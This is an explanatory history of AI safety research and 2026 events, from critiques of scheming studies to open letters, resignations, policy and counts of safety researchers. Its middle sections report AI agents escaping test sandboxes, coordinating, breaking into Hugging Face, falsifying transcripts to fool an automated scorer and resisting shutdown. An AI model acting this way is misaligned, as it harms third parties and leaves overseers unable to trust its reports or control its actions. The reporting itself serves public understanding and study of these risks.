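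The 2026 work on emergent misalignment gives some support to both sides. Researchers chose a behaviour they could measure and tested their explanation by intervening, as Nanda recommends. But they first had to discover that characters were involved, which OpenAI's team did by searching through millions of features. None of these results provides the guarantee the more ambitious researchers wanted, that a model has no other dangerous tendencies.

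### The comparison with ape language

By 2025 researchers had found deceptive behaviour in many tests of language models, and in one commercial model they had seen something close to a failure that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had analysed in theory a year earlier. In the field, an AI is said to be scheming when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that people did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (July 2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and ten colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute argued that most studies of scheming were not rigorous enough to settle whether current models do it, and compared the studies with attempts to teach language to apes.

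In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee, Washoe, and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which many people took as evidence that she could combine words. The psychologist Herb Terrace began a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, who he hoped would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees. But when Terrace recorded every session and analysed the videos, he found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. The evidence fitted the simpler explanation that apes sign almost at random until they get what they want. After Terrace published this in 1979, the field lost its funding.

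Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in research on scheming, where much of the evidence is anecdotal. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and used the website on the model's behalf.

Many studies also lack a proper comparison. In one, several models cheated at chess. The evidence against OpenAI's o3 was good, because it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. But the researchers also counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, and these could have been mistakes.

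The third complaint is that researchers have no agreed theory of what would count as scheming. A model that receives two conflicting instructions may sometimes follow the wrong one, which sounds sinister when one of them is to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver in the same way without seeming dangerous. They also object to words such as "pretending" and "willing", since a language model has no single identity and can play many characters, including malicious ones, without sharing their intentions.

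They wrote that they wanted better evidence because they took the risk seriously. They praised some of the studies they discussed, including the one on emergent misalignment, which had carefully tested when the behaviour appeared. They also thought that researchers' shared beliefs and close ties made bias more likely, which was part of a broader complaint that the field was insular.

A researcher who co-wrote four of the criticized papers welcomed the critique and accepted much of it, but replied that whether a test needs a comparison depends on its purpose. A test of how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use does need one, because it is easy to make a model misbehave by asking it to. A single clear case may be enough to show that a model *could* do something sophisticated, and can also disprove a company's claim that its model always follows the rules.

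He rejected the complaint about language, arguing that if a model is playing a character, we can reasonably describe what that character believes and wants. The character that matters most, he said, is the helpful assistant whom users normally meet. Another researcher added that deception means trying to make someone believe what you don't believe yourself, so nobody can define it without mentioning beliefs. The persona experiments support this side of the argument, because researchers found something inside the models that corresponds to a character and changes the models' behaviour across many subjects. The experiments don't establish that the character has beliefs in the sense that a deceptive person does.

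The warning about simpler explanations has held up better. Gupta and colleagues cite a study in which models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, apparently to preserve themselves. Nanda and a colleague found that much of this behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and the models' incentive to finish their task. People often leave out such details when they retell the results. In a July 2025 lecture, Hinton described a test in which a chatbot copied itself to another server after learning that researchers would replace it, and said that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down", according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026).

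A model that resists shutdown because its instructions are unclear could still do harm, but clearer instructions might fix it, whereas they would not fix a model that resists in order to survive. Gupta and colleagues therefore want researchers to run more demanding experiments for a claim about a model's motives than for one about what it did. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that artificial tests reveal little about how models behave in ordinary use, and instead studies public reports of incidents outside the laboratory.

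## 2026: incidents, resignations and calls to slow down

In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team and wrote that "the world is in peril". Around the same time, OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, which was meant to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. Warnings from inside AI companies hardly registered in the White House or Congress, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). Seven months later, another resignation from Anthropic drew more than 100 million views within days, and senators from both parties called for limits on AI. One reason for the stronger reaction was that AI agents had broken into real companies' computers over the summer.

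### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It turned off the safeguards that normally stop them, so that it could measure their full ability, and ran them on machines with no direct internet access. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and made it public. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it never intended to release.

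OpenAI wrote that the models were "hyperfocused" on the test and had broken in to get the answers. This was reward hacking, a problem that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had described ten years earlier. Sam Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

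OpenAI then let in three outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that came out of the field's growth in 2021. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, now of METR, had forecast for Open Philanthropy in 2020 when transformative AI would arrive. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand full transcripts of what the agents had done. In August, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) described a larger and stranger event than OpenAI's first statement had suggested.

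OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Roughly 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, so they had started looking for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, and so did not need to steal the answers. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify cheats. Most of the work that led to Hugging Face was an attempt to learn how the scorer operated so that they could fool it.

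Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that the scorer did not check the transcripts. Some agents nevertheless ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained false records of an agent's actions, though all the falsification they saw was small in scale. Between three and six agents briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

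The correction about motive matters because a company can protect the answers better if agents are breaking in to steal them. But if agents learn to falsify the record of what they did, the company can no longer rely on that record to discover other problems.

The evidence from the incident also avoids some of the faults that Summerfield and colleagues had found in research on scheming a year earlier. It was a large set of transcripts rather than an anecdote, and although OpenAI had told the agents to hack, nobody had told them to work together or deceive the scorer. The transcripts are still weak evidence that the agents wanted power or freedom. In every case the investigators saw in which agents wrote about falsifying their transcripts, they were trying to fool the scorer, not a person.

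Cotra was much more alarmed than this might suggest. In a personal essay that Platformer quotes, she wrote that the attack seemed to her "more than 50% of the way" to a complete takeover by AI. She was comparing it with the reward hacking known six months before, which usually involved one agent and a simple trick. She thought another jump of the same size could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that they would probably be capable of this within six months. Nobody can measure progress toward a takeover as a percentage, so the figure is best read as an expression of her surprise.

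#### What the investigation did for the field

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky complained that MIRI had not won over enough impressive supporters. A leading AI company that had lost control of its agents asked safety researchers in 2026 to explain what had happened, and they found an important error in the company's first account. METR had already urged companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate or review the worst of them, according to The Decoder. Newton reports that Anthropic hired METR in September to investigate its own incidents.

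Wijk and colleagues called their work "an excellent precedent" for independent investigation, but the terms gave OpenAI too much control. OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reports, and it could remove any non-public information from what they published, although they said they had noted any important removals. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. That may be the most worrying part of the incident, and the public has only the company's brief description of it.

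The investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to help analyse it. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. Anthropic reported them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organizations it had been able to contact by then had not noticed anything.

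Claude had not broken out of a sealed environment. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and because of a misunderstanding with the firm that helped run the tests, this was false. The three models behaved differently when they met signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company and carried on.
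- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the computers gave the year as 2026.
- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This seems fair for the research model but is harder to accept for Opus 4.7, which had correctly worked out its situation. Anthropic also conceded that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were not ideal. The company saw a hopeful pattern in the newest model's restraint but warned that three uncontrolled cases could not establish one.

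Meta also reported that its agents had escaped from test environments, and Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during its hacking tests, 17 by Anthropic's models and two by OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and nearly 1,400 by the end of August. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees had earlier asked their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The July letter was about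 the technology itself, and some of the companies' leaders signed it.

The letter argued that companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control them. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but unlike the pause letter of 2023, it did not ask anyone to stop. The tools would be technical and political, since a government that agreed to slow down would want to check that others were doing the same.

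The signatories included Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah and Jan Leike of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Shane Legg and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a first-day count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Senior people were overrepresented, so the letter is better evidence of leading researchers' views than of employees' views in general.

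Nate Soares of MIRI described the letter as "softpedaling". He wrote that experts disagreed about whether AI had a 2% to 20% chance of destroying civilization or one above 90%, and that a bridge would be closed at once if engineers disagreed about it in this way. He also objected that "emerging risks" could mean either models that hack other companies or machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought this was necessary to get so many signatures. The open letter of 2015 had gathered thousands of signatures in much the same way.

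#### Why a company might not slow down alone

According to the letter, each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. Axios compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose a company scores the possible outcomes like this:

| | Its rivals slow down | Its rivals race |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 3 | 0 |
| It races | 4 | 1 |

The company gains a point by racing, whatever its rivals do. If all of them reason this way, each ends up with 1 point instead of the 3 it could have had. An agreement that everyone can verify would let them choose the better outcome.

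Racing may not harm every company equally. A company that expects its own model to cause a disaster may lose more by racing than it gains, and slowing down is then its best choice whatever the others do. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, without waiting for an agreement, because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Anthropic, usually the more cautious of the two in public, said the same month that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By November, OpenAI had released Astra and an updated version, according to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026).

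### *An Alien Mind*

On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) argued in *An Alien Mind* that the central difficulty of alignment is generalization. A company can train a model to behave well in situations the company anticipates, but more capable models encounter situations increasingly unlike those in their training.

He described two main methods and a weakness in each. The first rewards a model for following written principles while it learns to do tasks. This works well on average but depends on what the training covers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not try to manipulate people, apparently because of their training, but they broke other rules that nobody had spelled out for that setting. The second method starts from the well-behaved characters a model has learned from human writing. Enough further training on very hard goals can teach such a model to distort its good reasoning to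 justify whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thought this had probably happened in recent incidents with another company's model, and Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 is consistent with this.

Since neither method is reliable, OpenAI had depended on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The company avoided training models on how this reasoning looks, so that the models would have no incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reported that the method was becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing down any reasoning.

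He concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that companies would often slow down voluntarily until they had common safety standards, and he wanted governments to prioritize international coordination. But he also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research toward recursive self-improvement, because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. His best reason for continuing was that people would need powerful, aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI. The plan to build an automated researcher and work with it on alignment resembled the Superalignment plan of 2023, except that OpenAI now expected to have the automated researcher before it had solved how to check the researcher's work.

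### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, including four months at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but expected the pressure to race to make companies cut corners.

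Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

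Newton counted 159 million views of Coxon's post by 10 September and another 41 million of Hubinger's. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared these figures with those for earlier resignations. Leike's posts about "shiny products" in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Sharma's letter in February 2026 drew about one million in its first 48 hours. Leike had led a famous team and wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Coxon was little known and had less to report, so neither seniority nor evidence can explain why he reached so many more people.

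Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against the AI industry for other reasons. In polls, opposition to new data centres became the majority view around February and March, and by September 77% of respondents in one survey were worried about electricity prices. People who already disliked the companies were ready to believe that they were dangerous. Hubinger's reply also mattered, since a company rarely lets a senior employee confirm such an accusation.

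The attack on Hugging Face is at least as plausible a cause. When Sharma resigned, few people had heard of an AI agent attacking a company, and by September the Hugging Face attack had been in the news for weeks. The data-centre backlash grew over the same months, so the view counts cannot separate their effects. Luck may also have contributed. Lichtenberg cites research on cascades, in which people come to accept a claim because they keep seeing others repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience is no evidence about the risk. Hubinger had been saying similar things to far fewer people since at least 2022.

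### Christiano's warning

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed Paul Christiano to its board on 9 September, the day after Coxon's post. Christiano had led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and was still a senior adviser at the government body that began as the American AI Safety Institute. According to the foundation, he also joined the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI, and would take no part in the government's work on OpenAI or in any government model evaluations.

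Christiano had long expected AI to improve fairly gradually, leaving time to make it safe. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said these numbers were meant to convey how big he thought the problem was and did not come from a model.

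His view had changed for two reasons. He thought companies might fully automate AI research within several months to several years, and that six months of such research could produce more progress in algorithms than the previous decade. The recent incidents had also convinced him that training agents to get as much reward as they can may lead them to undermine human control, a concern that had earlier been theoretical. He had never expected RLHF to be enough, and the main change was that he thought less time was left to find something better.

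In 2023 Christiano had argued that most useful safety work would happen while people could study nearly dangerous systems. He now said that this period had arrived and might be short. Some safety researchers regretted his decision to join OpenAI as a director, because they thought AI companies had already absorbed too much of the field and that a director could not criticize OpenAI freely. Christiano wrote in his announcement that joining was not an endorsement and that people should judge OpenAI by behaviour they could verify from outside.

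### Company leaders call for slower development

A few days later, Amodei went further than the July letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough and that "we must slow the pace" at which models improve, so that work on the risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026). This was a change for Amodei, who had argued for years that a careful company could lead by example while competing at full speed. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to his call.

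In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require companies to assess their models' risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the laboratories. The government could block dangerous training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

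#### Marketing and regulatory capture

Many people doubted the companies' motives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that some called Hubinger's statement calculated fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. A warning that a product could end the world also advertises its power. But Hubinger was giving such warnings before the product existed, and Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, although he still owned some in OpenAI. The charge is more convincing against the companies than against these two men. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* complained in June that both companies kept issuing warnings and then releasing bigger models.

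In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine. But Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and Karpf did not think the industry should be allowed to police itself, whatever its motives. The November proposals partly met this objection by giving powers to the government.

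They also drew an accusation of "regulatory capture" from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that companies shape rules to keep out competitors. Investors had made the same accusation about the July letter. It fits some of the proposals better than others. Required audits and tests cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, but a waiting period for much stronger models would affect the leading companies first.

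#### Was AI already speeding up AI research?

The case for slowing down soon rests on the claim that AI is about to accelerate its own development. In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capabilities rose at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Google DeepMind attributed an unusually good result from one of its Gemini 4 models to more computing power and investment.

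According to OpenAI's figures from September, its researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. But more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention (Fortune, 2026). Writing code is only one part of research, and if people remain the bottleneck in the other parts, automating coding may not speed up research much overall.

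Google DeepMind's finding is therefore a good reason to doubt that runaway improvement had begun by October. It is weaker evidence about the following year, because progress could speed up suddenly once AI can do the remaining parts too. The company's position was also not entirely settled. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

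### The government's response

State lawmakers reacted before most of Washington. On 4 September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws wrote in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. After Coxon's post, concern spread to Republicans. Ted Cruz, a strong advocate of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening", according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone*, and Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face.

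On 14 September President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). On 29 September he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month after that, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

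An outside auditor with regular access could examine more than the six days and limited dates that OpenAI allowed in the summer. But the companies would choose their auditors before the standards existed, and these commitments did not require anyone to slow down.

### Fears about unreleased models

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described models that were far more capable than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control even in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

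The number of sources makes the report credible as an account of what employees feared. Outsiders could not check whether the models justified those fears, and the accord's auditors had not yet started work. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could delay its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The attack on Hugging Face that summer supports Anthropic's point about internal models, because one of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI had never planned to release.

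## How many people and papers the field has had

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers, so every figure for the size of the field is an estimate. The most detailed public counts are probably Stephen McAleese's, published in 2022 and September 2025. He counted full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each work half-time on safety count as one.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 |
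| Governance, policy, advocacy and other work | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

At the end of 2013, MIRI had five full-time employees. In 2025, fewer people worked in the whole field than the number of AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day.

McAleese got these numbers by listing every organization he could find that worked on AI safety and estimating how many people at each one did that work. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made what he called an intuitive guess. In 2022 he also asked some of the organizations' staff. In 2025 he used one of Google's AI tools to find organizations, then visited their websites himself. The 2025 list had 70 technical organizations and between 45 and 49 others, depending on the version.

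Readers soon found that McAleese had overcounted some organizations and undercounted others. He had entered Apart Research, which runs research events for newcomers, twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. He gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 technical researchers, while one of its researchers estimated 18. Someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff did relevant work. Other people's estimates for 2022 ranged from 100 to 300, and the careers organization 80,000 Hours gave a 90% interval of 100 to 1,500. The totals are therefore precise enough to distinguish hundreds of people from thousands, but not 1,100 from 1,300.

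### How fast the field grew

McAleese fitted a curve to his figures for technical staff from 2010 to 2025, and it rises by 21% a year. At that rate the number doubles in

ln 2 / ln 1.21 ≈ 3.6 years.

His two headline counts imply faster growth. Technical staff doubled in three years, which works out at 26% a year:

(600 / 300)^(1/3) ≈ 1.26.

The same calculation gives 40% a year for the whole field and 71% for non-technical staff.

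Part of the gap arises because he didn't have staff numbers for earlier years, so he gave each organization its 2025 size in every year since it began. Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers on the list, so it also gets 30 in 2010, when it was a new start-up. MIRI gets 10 technical researchers in 2013, when it had one. The total for 2015 is about 50, but someone who was around at the time recalled 30 at most. In 2016 the total jumps above 100 because OpenAI and four other groups enter at their 2025 sizes.

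Overestimating the early numbers makes later growth look slower, and McAleese agreed that his figure for 2015 was too high. In 2022 he had assumed instead that each organization began with almost nobody and grew steadily to its current size, which made his curve rise by 28% a year.

We can also apply the 2025 method to 2022 and compare the result with what he counted that year. It gives about 400 technical staff and 290 others, not 300 and 100. Growth over the three years then looks much slower:

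| | Comparing the two counts | Projecting the 2025 list back to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 26% a year | about 15% a year |
| Non-technical staff | 71% a year | about 18% a year |
| Whole field | 40% a year | about 17% a year |

The right-hand column is too low because it leaves out all growth inside existing organizations. In that column, for example, Anthropic has 40 safety researchers from 2021, the year it started. The left-hand column is probably too high for non-technical staff, because organizations that McAleese missed or left out in 2022 look like new ones in 2025.

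Another error understates the growth in technical staff. The 300 counted in 2022 included about 80 people outside the listed organizations, such as independent researchers and trainees, and the 2025 list has no such category. Without those 80 people, technical staff grew from about 220 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, or 40% a year. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours used a stricter count and estimated that there were about 30 technical researchers in 2017 and 100 in 2022, which is growth of 27% a year. Growth of 20% to 30% a year fits most of this evidence.

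The fivefold rise in non-technical staff is the least reliable figure. One reader went through an early version of the 2022 list and reduced its 93 people to about 55, because several of the organizations did little or no work on AI safety. The 2025 list is broader, and includes 50 people at the European AI Office, which enforces the European Union's AI law, and 15 each at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which mostly study how AI affects society today. Whether these organizations belong on the list depends on what counts as AI safety, which is disputed. Some of the growth was real, since about 195 of the staff on the 2025 list worked at organizations that did not exist before 2023, including the government institutes.

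McAleese's 2022 curve projected 484 full-time-equivalent technical staff for 2025, but he counted 604. The projection was 20% too low, though this is a poor test of it because he searched more thoroughly for the second count. The curve also projected 1,000 researchers by 2028. If technical staff keep growing by 21% a year from 604, they will pass 1,000 in the first half of 2028.

No comparable count for 2026 seems to exist. If the field grew by 20% to 30%, and the year's incidents and resignations did not change the trend, it would have about 725 to 785 technical FTEs by late 2026.

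### Who is missing from the count

One academic pointed out to McAleese that he had in effect counted people at AI safety organizations. This left out many university researchers who work on safety without using the label or belonging to such a group. It also left out researchers who divide their time, for example between ordinary tests of language models and new alignment methods. McAleese accepted both points. The academic thought these omissions more than offset the inclusion of staff at safety organizations who do other work.

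Chinese researchers are another large omission. The technical list includes only one group in China, at Peking University. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that follows the subject, identified 28 key research groups there in 2026. If each had the equivalent of five full-time safety researchers, which is only a guess, they would add about 140 people.

The company figures also look low. The list gives Anthropic 40 technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, a total of 90. McAleese counted only teams that work on safety full-time, and he estimated their size partly from what they publish. One reader thought Google DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. OpenAI's Superalignment team alone had about 25 when the company dissolved it in 2024, though some of them may since have left safety work.

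Another reader noticed that each new count raised the figures for earlier years, as McAleese found people who had been working on safety for a long time. If that pattern continues, the reader argued, the true 2025 figure is 50% to 100% higher than the count, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. That correction is probably too large, because part of the upward revision came from the new assumption about organizations' past sizes, which is not evidence of how many people the count misses today.

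### Compared with capabilities research

Todd estimated in 2022 that more than 100,000 people worked on making AI more capable, about a thousand for each safety researcher he counted. McAleese didn't doubt that these capabilities researchers outnumbered safety researchers, but he thought 100,000 was far too high because he would include only people who advance the state of the art. The ratio could be ten to one or a thousand to one, depending on whether someone who adapts an existing model for a bank counts as a capabilities researcher.

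Growth rates may be easier to compare than totals. One of McAleese's readers noted that OpenAI had gone from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had more than tripled, and that the number of machine learning papers had doubled roughly every two years. The reader concluded that capabilities research was growing by perhaps 30% to 40% a year. If it grows by 35% while technical safety staff grow by 21%, the number of safety researchers per capabilities researcher changes each year by a factor of

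1.21 / 1.35 ≈ 0.90.

The ratio falls by a tenth every year, and so halves in a little over six years, even though the safety field is growing quickly. But this result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. OpenAI's employees include salespeople and lawyers, and if safety staff grew by 40% a year between 2022 and 2025, the ratio rose.

By March 2026 the business press was covering the imbalance. The columnist Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working to make AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". A large airliner carries 300 to 400 passengers, which is more than McAleese's figure of 90 but still tiny compared with the companies' total staff.

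McAleese and a reader discussed whether 1,100 people is too few. The reader compared the field with work on climate change, citing official figures of 690,900 full-time green jobs in Britain alone. Most of those people install or operate equipment, though, and AI safety has no equivalent work. McAleese replied that comparable efforts vary enormously in size, from one man for the law of gravitation to about 400,000 people for the Apollo programme. He thought a few thousand talented people could make progress on a major technical problem. The reader answered that having too few people would be a much worse mistake than having too many.

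### Counting papers

Papers are easier to track than jobs, but a count of them depends even more on how safety research is defined. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI research papers concerned safety. They found around 30,000 such papers from 2017 to 2022, an average of 5,000 a year. If McAleese's 300 technical researchers had written them all, each would have had to write about 17 a year. Most authors must therefore have been people he did not count, working on subjects such as the reliability and fairness of ordinary AI systems.

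Jan Kirchner and colleagues got far smaller numbers by counting only alignment research on the Alignment Forum and in preprints (papers posted before formal publication). Output rose from fewer than 20 items in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022, or by more than 80% a year. The number of researchers grew much more slowly over those years by any of the estimates. Forum posts increased faster than preprints, and a post can take just an afternoon to write, so the rise in output probably overstates how much more research people did.

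Concordia AI has counted Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced AI systems. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reported nearly 15 a month in the six months before May 2024, a substantial portion of them by 11 key groups. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* announced a new edition of the report on 14 July 2026. The new edition put the figure at about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

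Chinese output nearly quadrupled in a little over two years. The comparison is rough, because the 2024 figure is a six-month average and the later ones are for single months, which can be unusually busy before a conference deadline. The number of key groups also rose, from 11 to 28, which makes it less likely that one busy month explains the increase. EconoTimes reports that 20 of the 28 groups are at universities and that Shanghai AI Lab, a large research institute, co-wrote about a tenth of the papers. It also notes that the count does not show how many full-time jobs exist outside established institutions. A professor who publishes two safety papers a year may work mostly on other topics.

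The number of people who list some AI safety topics as interests on Google Scholar has grown faster than the number of jobs or papers. In 2022 McAleese found 45 people who listed "AI governance", and by 2025 there were more than 300. Adding an interest to a profile takes a few seconds, so this is better evidence that the subject became respectable than that six times as many people were working on it.

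#### Does output grow with the number of researchers?

McAleese also tried to estimate how much more the field would publish as it grew. He used Lotka's law, an old rule of thumb about scientific publishing, in which the number of authors *Y* who publish *X* items is

*Y* = *C* / *X*ⁿ.

Here *C* is the number of authors with exactly one item, and *n* describes how quickly the number of authors falls as the number of items rises. For six months of posts on the Alignment Forum, he found that *C* = 80 and *n* = 2.3 fitted best. The formula then gives 80 authors with one post, about 16 with two, 6 with three and 2 with five.

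McAleese concluded that doubling the number of researchers would double the number of posts. The formula gives this result only because *C* multiplies every term. The result therefore depends on newcomers including the same proportion of very productive people as the existing researchers do. That could fail if the most committed people joined first, or if there are too few experienced researchers to train the rest. He also noted that more posts do not necessarily mean faster progress, and that extra people help most when a problem divides into parts that separate teams can work on.

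### What the researchers work on

McAleese gave each technical organization on his 2025 list one main topic. Adding up the staff by topic, without the duplicate entry for Apart Research, gives the following totals:

| Main topic | FTEs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| General or mixed technical work | 200 | Google DeepMind, Apart Research |
| Interpretability | 122 | Anthropic, Goodfire |
| Evaluations | 100 | Britain's AI Security Institute, METR |
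| Safety of language models | 82 | OpenAI, MIT |
| All other topics | 110 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research |

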